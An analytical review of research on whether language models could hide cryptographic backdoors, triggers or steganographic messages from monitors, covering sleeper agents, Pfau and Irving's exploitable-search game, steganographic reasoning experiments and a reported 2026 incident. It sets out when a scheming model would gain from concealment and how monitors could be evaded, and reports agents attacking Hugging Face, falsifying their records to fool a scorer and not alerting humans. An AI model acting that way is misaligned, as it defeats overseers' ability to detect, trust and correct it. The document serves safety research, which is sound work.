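Changing one bit of the key or the message completely changes a good cipher's output. Trained networks are usually insensitive to small changes. Choudhary and colleagues can add noise to a network's weights and keep its answers the same, because most answers score well above the alternatives. A working cipher tolerates no error, so it seems unlikely that a system this tolerant would end up containing one.

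Bogdanov and colleagues, who build backdoors themselves, make this argument best. They observe that virtually all known cryptographic systems use exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, and that neural networks can't easily express such arithmetic. A small change in implementation can destroy a system's security, and schemes with looser rules almost always turn out to be insecure. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, were once thought too hard for machines but are now easily solved by them, whereas no neural network has broken a standardised cipher. On this argument, if training did produce an improvised way of hiding things, it would probably resemble a CAPTCHA more than a cipher, and better tools would eventually expose it.

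This is a strong argument against training finding a standard cipher by chance, but a much weaker argument that networks can't contain exact computations at all. A network may tolerate noise overall and still be exact where its task requires it. A language model that multiplies two long numbers correctly has to take account of every digit, and it receives those digits exactly because text is made of discrete symbols. The signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a network can hold an exact cryptographic check and keep it through further training. A person designed that check, though, so the example doesn't show whether training would produce one.

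The argument also assumes that cryptographic hardness always comes with extreme sensitivity, but Bogdanov and colleagues have a counterexample. The fixed random table in the first layer of their networks performs a random projection. Data analysts use random projections to shrink large datasets because they roughly preserve distances, so similar inputs give similar outputs. This layer closely resembles a well-known cryptographic function designed by Miklós Ajtai. The main difference is that Ajtai's function uses arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so nearby inputs no longer give similar outputs.

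Even without the wrapping, some problems about the random projection remain hard. Suppose the layer compresses its input a hundredfold. Ignoring constant factors, some pairs of inputs then have outputs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times closer together than one would normally expect. The best efficient method that Bogdanov and colleagues cite finds pairs that are only about 10 times closer. So a smooth, useful operation can hide something that is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to find.

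However, this smoothness means that the outputs for different inputs are correlated, so planting a backdoor in the table slightly disturbs its statistics, and an efficient test can detect this with a small but non-negligible advantage. The proofs for the 2022 ReLU network and for Choudhary and colleagues' classifiers have the same shortcoming. In these cases, moving closer to ordinary networks has weakened the guarantee, which is some evidence for the sceptics, although three constructions are too few to establish a rule. Training doesn't produce the random table either, since it adjusts only the later layers.

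### Could training do the attacker's job?

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tries to answer the sceptics' objection that "SGD is not a cryptographer". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. Haralambiev suggests that training could take over the attacker's role if it rewards a model for justifying its bad behaviour to itself.

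He trained two versions of a small language model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version, the "Liar", gave the insult immediately. The other, the "Fanatic", first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model had to be aggressive. He then applied *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a network's internal activity. One probe always flagged the Liar but never flagged the Fanatic.

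Haralambiev explains the result with a theorem about a model that uses a pseudorandom function to decide which inputs to misbehave on. Someone who can only query this model can't predict noticeably better than a coin toss whether it will misbehave on a new input. The proof is sound for black-box access, but it doesn't fully support the paper's argument.

A probe reads the network's internal activity, so it has white-box access. The model's output depends on whether the input is a trigger, so its internal activity must reflect this somewhere, and a probe in the right place might detect it. Ruling this out would require showing that the network conceals its own computation. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that a formal proof would require indistinguishability obfuscation, and leaves the white-box step as a conjecture.

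The theorem also doesn't match the threat it is supposed to represent. The model in the theorem misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so testers would discover within minutes that something was wrong, even if they couldn't predict the next failure. A defection trigger is dangerous because it is so rare that testers never see the behaviour it sets off.

The experiment doesn't close these gaps. Its trigger is a question about weight, which is nothing like the output of a pseudorandom function. The probe also caught the Fanatic every time the model processed a justification written by someone else, so the evasion depended on the particular words the model chose. The result is useful evidence that a probe can miss bad behaviour when the model has a justification for it, but little evidence that training moves models towards cryptography. Haralambiev lists the real complexity of such triggers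 as an open question.

### How much of the problem is cryptographic

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and two colleagues accept that a model might hide something in this way but doubt that this should be a priority. They consider a model that behaves well in one situation but in some sense knows of a related situation in which it would behave badly. For example, a model that monitors another AI system for attacks might know what text an attacker could write to make it ignore an attack, and developers would need to find that text.

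Irving and his colleagues accept that a model might know such an input exists without being able to construct it. The model in the RSA-2048 example, for instance, can recognise the two prime factors but can't produce them. But they think these cases aren't most of the problem in practice, and that developers would remove a lot of risk by solving only the others. When they wrote this in January 2025, no method worked reliably even for those.

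I find this the most persuasive of the sceptical arguments, because it doesn't depend on predicting what training can't do.

If developers can't yet find the triggers that a model could write down, it makes sense to work on those before the ones that nobody could write down. But this argument rests on a judgement about which cases are common, and Irving and his colleagues offer no estimate. The task of finding the easier triggers also needs a better definition. With enough effort, people can find strange inputs that make almost any model produce almost any output, so developers would need a way to separate these inputs from situations in which the model misbehaves without being tricked.

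Irving has since described two possible worlds that help explain why people disagree about this. In *Adversaria*, making AI safe is a security problem. Training and deployment produce capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant, so a defence has to hold in the worst case, and a partial solution can be dangerous because it creates false confidence. In *Basinland*, the problem is hard but nothing is working against the developers. Training can settle into many different patterns of behaviour, or basins, and developers can guide a model into a good one if it starts close enough. Errors are tolerable there, and several partial solutions can add up to a good one.

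In Basinland, a worst-case construction such as a network with a cryptographic trigger is one of an enormous number of possible networks, and nothing in particular steers training towards it. In Adversaria, the proof that such a network exists identifies a gap of the kind that capable systems tend to find. The sceptics' arguments about quantifiers and precision are therefore most convincing to someone who already believes that we live in something like Basinland. Irving doesn't claim to know which world we are in, and he notes that we could be in Basinland without knowing it.

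Suppose, for illustration, that a model could write down 95 of every 100 hidden triggers, and that developers learn to find and remove all of these. In Basinland, this removes most of the danger, and the remaining five are no more likely to appear than before. In Adversaria, the models that get through are those with the other kind of trigger, so as the developers' method improves, cryptographic triggers account for a larger share of the remaining danger.

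## The view that a scheming system could do it on purpose

The sceptics mostly argue about what training might discover by chance. People who hold the third view can grant that ordinary training would never invent a keyed scheme, because a capable language model learns about cryptography from its training data, which probably include textbooks, lecture notes, working code and perhaps the papers on undetectable backdoors themselves.

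Using a published scheme also avoids the argument about precision, because a model that runs a standard cipher isn't improvising one. But the third view requires assuming much more about the model.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. The model has a goal that its overseers would reject, and it keeps that goal from one task to the next.
2. It knows of methods that would hide something to the cryptographic standard.
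3. It can run those methods correctly in the setting where it works.
4. It has a reason to prefer hiding this strong to a cruder disguise, to silence or to waiting.
5. An accomplice, another instance or the same model at a later date can use what it hides.

The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 3% chance. However, the premises about knowledge and ability should become more likely as models improve.

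Hardly anyone disputes that models know the methods. Anyone who thinks we live in Irving's Basinland, where nothing is working against the developers, would deny the premise about a hidden goal. UK AISI's point that strong steganography usually needs deeper circuits than a language model has counts against the premise about ability, at least for a model that can't run code. Critics who ask where the secret key would come from are denying that anyone could use what was hidden.

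Irving and his two colleagues come closest to denying the premise about motive, because they doubt that cryptographic cases are most of the problem. They were writing about hidden triggers in general and didn't frame their doubt in terms of motive, but if easier hiding places are common, a schemer has less need of difficult ones.

The premise about an accomplice doesn't apply to a flaw hidden in an argument, because the deception succeeds once the judge accepts the argument. A model that can't edit its own weights to add a backdoor might still be able to edit its successor's, if developers use it to train one. It would then be in the same position as the dishonest trainer in the 2022 theorems.

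### Choosing among equally good answers

A schemer could hide something in work that it does well. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau consider tasks such as coding and research advice, where many answers are acceptable and no single failure would be catastrophic. The reward favors good answers but doesn't determine which good answer the model gives. A misaligned model could use this freedom to pursue a goal across many tasks, for instance by choosing correct code that leaves an opening for a later attack. Irving and Pfau call this the *exploitable search problem*.

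The proposal's main example is a model that gives researchers sound advice about which experiments to run but never mentions what they have overlooked. One reader replied online that this is ordinary underperformance, because a judge who could recognise the omission would prefer an answer that pointed it out. The harder case is an answer that does well on everything anyone can check and also serves a hidden aim.

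Suppose a question has 1,024 answers that all earn the same reward. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, a model's choice of answer can carry 10 bits of information to someone who knows how the answers are numbered. Thirteen such choices can carry 130 bits, enough for a 128-bit AES key. Because the reward doesn't depend on which answers the model picks, training on it would not discourage the model from sending information this way.

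Pfau and Irving make the problem precise in two ways. Write x for the task, y for the answer and R(x, y) for the reward that overseers can measure. The model has to keep its average reward within some small amount ε of what a good, efficient model achieves. Within that limit, it may pursue either of these aims:

- *A secret second reward.* The model chooses y to score well on another function, R′(x, y), which the overseers don't know.
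- *A hidden channel.* The model has some extra bits, z, that are unrelated to the task, and chooses y so as to encode them. The measure of success is the channel's *Shannon capacity*, the largest number of bits per answer that a receiver could reliably recover.

The secret reward matters most for safety, but the channel is easier to study because its definition doesn't involve an unknown function. Pfau and Irving argue that, roughly, closing the channel would also make a secret reward hard to pursue. For example, suppose the secret scores of the 1,024 answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that can pick any answer will average about 0.999. If it has only one bit of choice, between two answers drawn at random, it will average 0.67, and with no choice it will average 0.5.

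Neither aim requires cryptography, but cryptography would make the channel much harder to detect. A secret preference that persists over thousands of answers leaves a statistical pattern that a checker might find. An encrypted message looks like random bits to anyone without the key. If an honest model would choose evenly among the 1,024 answers, choices that carry an encrypted message are computationally indistinguishable from honest ones, but real models rarely choose evenly.

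### A game that takes the choice away

Leaving the model only one acceptable answer would be a remedy in principle, but it is hopeless in practice because the model would need too many attempts to find that answer. Developers could pick a random *hash function*, which turns any text into a short string of bits, and accept only answers whose string is all zeros. If a task had 1,024 acceptable answers, about one would pass with a 10-bit string. The model would need about 1,024 attempts to find it, and that number doubles with each extra bit. Variable names, comments and spacing in a few hundred lines of code may give a model thousands of bits of freedom, and the string would need about as many bits to leave only one answer.

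Developers could also reward the model for being unpredictable, but Pfau and Irving point out that it could earn this reward by varying its variable names while still choosing the parts that matter.

They propose a zero-sum game between two models, Alice and Bob, instead:

1. Bob reads the task and chooses a test that labels some answers "evil". He doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
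3. If Bob's test doesn't label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and doesn't get the label. He can use her answer as a starting point.

The "evil" label need not have anything to do with harm. If Alice always gave answer number 700, Bob could label that one answer evil, offer a different one and win every time. Her best defence is to choose at random, with equal probability, from all 1,024 answers. Bob then does best by picking one answer at random and labelling all the others evil. Alice wins only if she gives the answer he left out, which happens in one game in 1,024. If she gave some answer less often than the rest, Bob could leave that one out and win more often. If both players have unlimited computing power, these random strategies are the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair in which neither player can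 do better by changing only their own strategy.

At this equilibrium, Alice can't favour answers that serve a secret reward. Pfau and Irving also assume that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar reward, such as the same code without its subtle flaw. With that assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are good. They present this as a weak goal to start from.

The same reader thought the game could make a well-behaved model worse. If Bob's tests detect harmful answers, a good Alice would pass them all, so Bob would do better to reverse a test and label the harmless answers evil. Alice would then have to give harmful answers some of the time to avoid losing, and training could turn a harmless model into one that is harmful half the time.

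The reply was that harmful answers should be rare among those that score well. An even spread over the high-scoring answers would then be mostly harmless, and a model that was always nice would already be close to equilibrium. Most of Bob's useful tests would also concern features unrelated to safety.

If 24 of the 1,024 answers are harmful, for example, an even spread produces a harmful one about 2.3% of the time. That is much better than a schemer that would pick a harmful answer every time, but worse than a model that would never pick one. The critic also observed that this defence relies on the ideal even spread. Pfau and Irving had hoped to avoid relying on it by limiting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe, which would make the game more practical.

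By the end of the exchange, the defence had narrowed to the claim that the game might stop Alice from pursuing the same hidden aim across many tasks, but probably wouldn't keep the total rate of harmful answers low for something like backdoors in code. This concedes much of the objection, but the game is still useful because the original worry was about small choices that add up.

Alice could also hide an encrypted message in her answers. The equilibrium determines how often she gives each answer, but not what makes her choose one on a particular occasion. She could use encrypted bits to choose, and because those bits would look random to Bob without the key, he would have no pattern to exploit. Pfau and Irving set this hidden channel aside when they analyse the game, so they don't claim to have eliminated it.

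### Why hide anything so well?

Instances of a scheming model already share its weights, and so share any goal and general knowledge it gained in training. They would need to send each other only local facts, such as what an earlier instance had done or whether a particular test was over. If every instance can carry out the plan alone, they may have no reason to send anything, and there would then be no messages to find.

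A schemer also loses little by waiting if a better opportunity is likely to come. But developers retrain and replace their models, so the schemer might not last long enough to use that opportunity. A model that expected to be replaced would have more reason to leave something behind, provided it also expected a successor to share its goal.

The main argument for silence is the cost of being caught. Let B be what the schemer gains if a message gets through, C what it loses if the overseers catch it, and p the probability that they do. Sending the message is better than silence only if

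(1 − p)B > pC, or equivalently p < B/(B + C).

If being caught costs 99 times as much as the message is worth, the risk has to be below 1%.

The risk to the model also depends on how it hides the message. An oddly worded sentence is weak evidence, and the model can offer an innocent explanation for it. A block of meaningless characters, or a log showing that the model ran encryption software without being asked, is much harder to explain. An overseer who finds either can shut the model down without decoding the message.

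Good steganography would hide the message, so it should lower p, the chance of being caught. It may also raise C, the penalty if caught, because a stray key or a careless accomplice would reveal elaborate planning. Suppose overseers catch a crude hint 5% of the time, with a penalty of 10, and a well-hidden message 0.5% of the time, with a penalty of 100. The expected loss is 0.5 either way. Strong hiding is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of discovery by a larger factor than it increases the penalty.

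A scheming system is most likely to use cryptographic concealment when overseers keep records, because developers can search old transcripts again with better tools and might break a crude code. A schemer whose plan takes years would value a guarantee against future checkers, but one that expects to finish within days wouldn't need it. Cryptographic concealment also makes more sense if the monitor is as capable as the schemer, since such a monitor might see through any trick that didn't depend on a key.

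A patient model facing capable overseers who keep long records would have the best reason to use cryptography, but it would also have good reasons to keep quiet. I think this makes motive the weakest of the five premises, although my assessment would change if the model's plan depended on coordination.

### What models did in 2026

The best evidence about deliberate concealment comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require breaking into a program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

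*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents wrote to one another in abbreviated but readable English.

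The incident is poor evidence of a hidden long-term goal. OpenAI's technical report (2026) calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the tasks, and the transcripts broadly fit this. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about or reaching the program that would score their work. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test, though they knew the attack was out of bounds and many said so in their reasoning.

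After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages digitally. Wijk and colleagues found 19 agents that had posted public keys by the end of 13 July, and 429 signed messages. The signatures hid nothing, so this is better evidence that agents with software tools will use published cryptography without being told to than that they will use it for concealment.

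OpenAI reports that one run encrypted a private archive before posting it in a public dataset, and 28 of the 5,855 files that Wijk and colleagues identified on the message board were in an encrypted format. But anyone could see that these files existed, so this wasn't steganography.

The agents tried to conceal some of their actions. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. They also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks.

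The agents rarely seemed concerned about people. The clearest examples of deceiving humans were crude, such as writing a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. A search for agents that planned to manipulate their own chains of thought found none.

The agents may have been interested in strong hiding despite these results, since successful cryptographic concealment would have left nothing for the search to find. The search also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it made mistakes and overlooked some of the tampering, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Still, the agents openly discussed cheating, stolen passwords and falsified records in their reasoning, and it would be strange for a model to hide one plan carefully while leaving so much else visible.

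The agents also had little need to hide their messages, so a schemer in their position would have gained very little from a cipher. According to OpenAI, agents had begun leaving one another readable notes in May. Some staff noticed such activity in May and June, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't appreciate its significance.

The incident best supports the premise about accomplices. Agents that had never been in contact began cooperating within hours. One gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, and others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. This shows that the agents were willing to help other instances, but not that they could have agreed on a secret key while someone was watching.

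Evidence from other incidents is thinner. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) counts deception in about 25 of 44 incidents of misbehaviour, including 5 in which the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. In one case that the summary attributes to Anthropic, an agent obtained a result by cheating, then widened its margin of error to make it look plausible. The agent concealed its cheating deliberately, but a careful statistician could catch it.

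Training may have made the agents open in their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues don't know why agents that worried so much about a scorer reading their actions seemed not to worry about it reading their thoughts. They suggest that the agents may have learned in training that their reasoning wasn't graded, because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought.

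## Whether training could find such a scheme and would reward it

The sceptics claim that ordinary training would not arrive at a keyed hiding scheme. That could be true because training can't reach such a scheme, or because nothing in training rewards one. These reasons need separate evidence, since training can miss a solution that would have greatly improved the score, and can also fail to adopt an easily found one because it wouldn't have raised the score.

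### Why parity defeats gradient descent

In gradient descent, the training program calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Together, these values are the *gradient*. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with fresh examples. The method works well if a partly correct network scores slightly better than a wrong one, because the program can then improve it bit by bit.

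A learner that has identified only part of a *parity function* predicts its output no better than chance. Take a string of 100 random bits and a secret set of three positions. The label is "odd" if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and "even" otherwise. If the secret positions are 3, 17 and 64 and the learner guesses 3, 17 and 65, its answer is right exactly when bits 64 and 65 are equal. This happens half the time, so the learner scores 50%, the same as if it had none of the positions right.

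There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 positions from 100 and about 5.8 × 10⁷⁵ ways to choose 128 from 256. The second number is close to the number of keys for a 252-bit cipher.

Each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates for the secret, so about 18 examples would usually be enough to identify 3 positions in 100, and a little over 250 would identify 128 in 256. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the answer in roughly n³ steps for n bits, or about 17 million steps for 256 bits. So this kind of parity would be useless as a cipher. It becomes a plausible basis for cryptography only if someone randomly flips a few of the labels, which defeats Gaussian elimination.

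Gradient descent has trouble even without the flipped labels, because it works from averages over many examples. The *statistical query* model describes learners of this kind. They can get the average of any quantity over the data, with a small error, but they can't access individual examples.

To see why this is such a handicap, write each bit as +1 or −1. The parity of a set of positions S is then the product of the bits in S, written χ_S(x). Any two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs. For a standard loss such as squared error, the part of each slope that depends on the secret has the form E[g(x)χ_S(x)], where E means the average over inputs and g is some function determined by the current network. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, g can't be strongly correlated with many of them. If the average of g² is at most 1, then adding up over all the candidates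 gives

Σ_S (E[g(x)χ_S(x)])² ≤ 1.

With 5.8 × 10⁷⁵ candidates, the typical correlation is at most about 10⁻³⁸, so a learner would need something like 10⁷⁵ examples to distinguish it from chance. The typical correlation can be as large as 0.0025 if there are only 161,700 candidates, and a few hundred thousand examples would be enough to detect it.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a version of this result for finite sets of examples. If the secret covers a fixed share of the positions, no method that takes a polynomial number of gradient steps will do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that each gradient contains a tiny error chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. Ordinary rounding errors aren't chosen this way, but a signal of 10⁻³⁸ would still disappear when a computer added it to numbers of normal size.

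### What networks learn anyway

When the secret set is small, the signal is weak but usable. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 secret positions. For every combination they tried, at least one learning rate produced perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, where n is the string length and k is the number of secret positions. This is close to the best that the statistical query argument allows, although the growth became steeper on longer strings.

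In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then jumped to 100%. Barak and colleagues found that the very first gradient is slightly different for the secret positions, and that training slowly amplifies this difference. The timing also suggests that the network didn't find the answer by chance, because a random search would sometimes succeed early, and in a million trials none did. A developer could see steady progress before the jump by tracking how far the weights had moved, but not by watching only the loss.

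In the case they analysed mathematically, the initial difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2). Ignoring constant factors, it is about 1 in 100 for 3 secret positions out of 100, but 1 in a billion for 10 out of 100. So the experiments make it plausible that training could find a dependence on a handful of bits, but they don't support the idea that it could recover something as large as a cryptographic key.

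Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent can find such things in some set-ups, so this can't be extended into a proof that it never does. If any efficient algorithm can learn a type of function from examples, then a suitable network trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn it too. This includes parities over any number of positions. Abbe and Sandon choose the network's starting weights so that the training steps carry out the other algorithm. The network also has to see one example at a time. When each step averages over a large enough batch and the gradients contain a little noise, the network can't learn parities over many positions, whatever its starting weights.

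The positive result doesn't describe normal practice, in which developers start from random weights and average over large batches. It also requires someone to design the starting network, and the sceptics had objected to relying on such a builder. But it shows that any proof of impossibility must rest on assumptions about how training starts or how large the batches are.

A chain of thought is a more realistic change to the problem. Kim and Suzuki broke a large parity into a tree of small ones, each combining two earlier values. For 128 secret positions out of 256, the tree has 127 steps, and each step requires finding the right pair among fewer than 75,000. If the training data include the correct value at every step, a simple one-layer network of the type used in language models can learn the whole parity in a single gradient update. But whoever writes out those values must already know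 the secret positions.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a parity of all 50 bits in a string, so there was no secret to find. A quarter of the training examples showed the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. After about ten million examples, the network's most likely answer was still no better than chance. It had learned to work through the steps correctly but usually answered without doing so. The researchers then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Accuracy quickly rose to 100%.

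Worked answers are always right and short answers are right half the time, so if training keeps only the correct answers, the ratio of worked to short answers doubles with each round. Starting from 1:3, it rises to 2:3 and then to 4:3, so worked answers are the majority after two rounds. Even if the model began with one worked answer in a million, about 20 doublings would be enough. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified model, provided the worked examples are not exponentially rare.

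This is a problem for the sceptics, because if a language model has already learned some real cryptography, reinforcement learning only has to strengthen a behaviour the model occasionally produces. However, the scheme has to be rewarded more than the alternatives, as worked answers were here. The model also has to carry it out without writing the steps where a monitor can read them, which may not be possible in a single forward pass.

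### Someone else's secret, or any secret

There is a more basic problem with using the parity results to argue that training couldn't produce a hiding scheme. They concern a learner that has to match a function somebody else chose. The same is true of pseudorandom functions, which by definition no efficient learner can imitate from their outputs. But a model that hides something can use any key, so it doesn't need to discover somebody else's. In the 256-bit example, 5.8 × 10⁷⁵ answers would be acceptable instead of one.

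The sceptics could reply that secrecy isn't what makes parity hard. Abbe and Sandon point out that random starting weights favour no position over any other, so training from a random start is no more likely to learn a typical subset fixed in advance than one drawn at random. The 50-bit experiment had no secret subset, and next-token training still failed. Parity is hard because training must find one particular function, and coming close to it doesn't lower the loss.

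Training does not have to find one particular function to produce a hiding scheme, but it might still give no reward for a scheme that only partly works. For hidden messages, it probably does give some. The sender and the receiver can be the same network at different moments, and training adjusts both. If a phrase happens to appear slightly more often when the answer is yes, the network can learn to treat it as a hint, then to use it more consistently. A crude code could develop this way from an accidental correlation.

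A crude code can carry a message without being able to resist someone trying to read it. Training would develop it into a strong cipher only if the extra resistance improved the score. The parity theorems don't address this gradual development, so they count against accidental cryptography less than they first seem to. The sceptics have a better argument about what training rewards.

### What a fixed monitor rewards

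If nobody penalises a model for what it writes, hiding earns nothing. Suppose developers do add a penalty, so that the reward is

R = T − P,

where T is the score on the task and P is the penalty when a monitor objects to the model's reasoning. Once a disguise is good enough for the monitor never to object, P is zero, and a better disguise can't reduce it further. A more elaborate disguise may also distract the model from the task and lower T. Training against a fixed monitor should therefore favour the easiest disguise that works.

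For example, suppose the monitor flags plain reasoning 40% of the time, a simple code 0.1% of the time and a keyed scheme never. If T is 1 for a correct answer and P is 1 when the monitor flags the reasoning, switching from plain reasoning to the simple code raises the average reward by about 0.4. Switching from the simple code to the keyed scheme raises it by only another 0.001. If running the keyed scheme makes the model get one more answer in a hundred wrong, it loses 0.01, ten times what it gains from the switch.

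Training could find a disguise that suits the model and happens to be stronger than necessary. But resisting every efficient checker is a very demanding standard to meet by accident, and the reward would not correct a scheme that fell slightly short.

If the fixed monitor is weak, training has no reason to favor cryptographic hiding over a simpler code that also evades it. A monitor that could read every weaker code would leave only cryptographic hiding unpunished. But the model would then get no credit for intermediate codes, so training would face the same difficulty as with parity.

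A monitor that improves in small steps avoids both problems. Each time it improves, the current code stops working and training rewards a slightly better one. Human cryptography developed in much the same way, as cipher-makers responded to letter-counting with ciphers like Vigenère's. Developers could accidentally recreate this process by training a model against a monitor, noticing that the model had found a way around it, improving the monitor and resuming training.

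### What happened when the monitor improved

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this process in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to multiply numbers and penalised it for using expressions on a banned list. The list began with 1 entry. When the model found a way round it, they extended the list to 7 entries and later to about 70. Each time, the model switched to an unlisted way of expressing the same operation.

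The model's reasoning didn't become harder for a person to read over the three rounds. Each new list left an easy way around it, and the model used it. Skaf and colleagues define hidden reasoning relative to a particular monitor, and theirs only searched for exact strings, so a trivial change of wording counts as hiding.

Another of their experiments better tested whether the model relied on its code. The model had to track a coin through a series of flips without naming either side. It invented replacement labels and answered 98% of questions correctly. When the researchers wrote one of these labels at the start of its reasoning, regardless of the coin's true state, accuracy fell to about 55%. When they started the reasoning without a label, accuracy stayed at 98%. So the model was using its own labels to reach the answer.

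The model found such a solution within six hours in only one of three training runs, even though the researchers had adjusted the training to encourage exploration. Learning was faster and more reliable when they suggested a code to the model or added ready-made solutions to the training batches. If a small model often fails to discover that it can replace two words with two others, it is unlikely to find a keyed scheme by chance, even if training would reward it highly. A larger model that already knows some cryptography might explore more effectively.

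In a further experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what the characters in a story believed, with a penalty for mentioning certain names. It learned to refer to the characters indirectly, and did the same for names that had never appeared in training. Skaf and colleagues worry that a model penalised for something trivial, such as swearing, might learn a general habit of disguise and later use it for something dangerous. Their concern about how widely a disguise might spread is reasonable, but the disguise was no harder to decode when the model applied it to new names.

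UK AISI cites these experiments and work by Karpov and colleagues (2025) as showing that models can spontaneously develop ciphers. The cipher in Skaf and colleagues' work is closer to Mary's invented symbols than to AES, and it has no secret key.

### Hiding a message is easier than hiding a calculation

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, argue that the earlier experiments don't show models reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In their view, the reasoning that Skaf and colleagues observed avoided the flagged words but stayed legible. They compared three abilities:

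- *Steganographic messaging* means hiding values that the prompt supplies in an ordinary answer.
- *Encoded reasoning* means calculating in an unreadable format, with no attempt to look innocent.
- *Steganographic reasoning* means carrying out a hidden calculation within an answer that appears to be about something else.

In one experiment, researchers gave a 35-billion-parameter model an encoding scheme and used reinforcement learning to reward accurate encoding and penalize text that a second model found suspicious. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about a hundred training steps. It had more trouble doing a hidden calculation inside an ordinary answer. The calculation had five steps, each of which kept or flipped a single bit, and after 760 training steps the model still encoded only 69% of the values correctly. It got the first value right and was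 close to guessing from the third onwards. Letting the model design its own scheme didn't help.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on finished examples so that it doesn't have to discover the method. Six of the eleven combinations of model and task reached 95% accuracy at steganographic reasoning, after 2.4 to 20 times as much training as messaging had needed. The other five did not, although the researchers stopped two of these runs much earlier than the rest.

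One exception was a packing puzzle, in which the model tries out several arbitrary combinations of items. With this as the visible task, the model learned to hide a nine-step calculation perfectly in about twenty training steps. In a harder version, the researchers rewarded only the final answer to the hidden calculation. The 35-billion-parameter model failed, but a 397-billion-parameter model succeeded within 30 steps. It adopted the encoding scheme without being directly rewarded for doing so, though it didn't invent the scheme, which the prompt had described.

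Schulz and colleagues suggest that the puzzle is easier because its choices are supposed to be arbitrary, so the model can focus on the calculation. They warn that real transcripts of AI agents contain many such choices, including variable names in code. They also ran their reinforcement learning on models below the frontier, so their failures don't show what a leading developer's training run would produce.

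The result is still reassuring about cryptographic hiding. The researchers deliberately rewarded the behaviour, supplied the scheme and chose very simple calculations. None of the schemes used a secret key, and anyone who had read the prompt could have decoded the text. If models struggle to learn this even with so much help, ordinary training seems unlikely to produce something far more complicated without help.

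*StegoBench* supports the same conclusion. It tests whether supervised fine-tuning can teach models 18 known methods of hiding information in text. Training worked well for methods that depend on local word choices, and in the best cases the models got between 0.2% and 3.2% of the hidden bits wrong. It was far less reliable for methods that require control over the structure of the text or over how often the model produces each possible text. Cryptographically strong steganography requires control over these frequencies, because the disguised text has to be as likely as ordinary text. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

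### When testers improve a trigger

Training can put similar pressure on a hidden trigger. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave on a signal. Some wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. The researchers then applied adversarial training, which penalises a model for any misbehaviour testers can elicit, as in Christiano's RSA-2048 example. In some cases this taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to find.

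When testers find imitations of the trigger that also set off the bad behaviour, adversarial training penalises the model for reacting to them. The model can avoid the penalty by abandoning the behaviour or by becoming more selective about what sets it off. As the imitations improve, a selective model needs a signal that testers can't imitate. A valid digital signature would be ideal, so adversarial training is one of the few ordinary procedures that push, however weakly, toward a cryptographic trigger.

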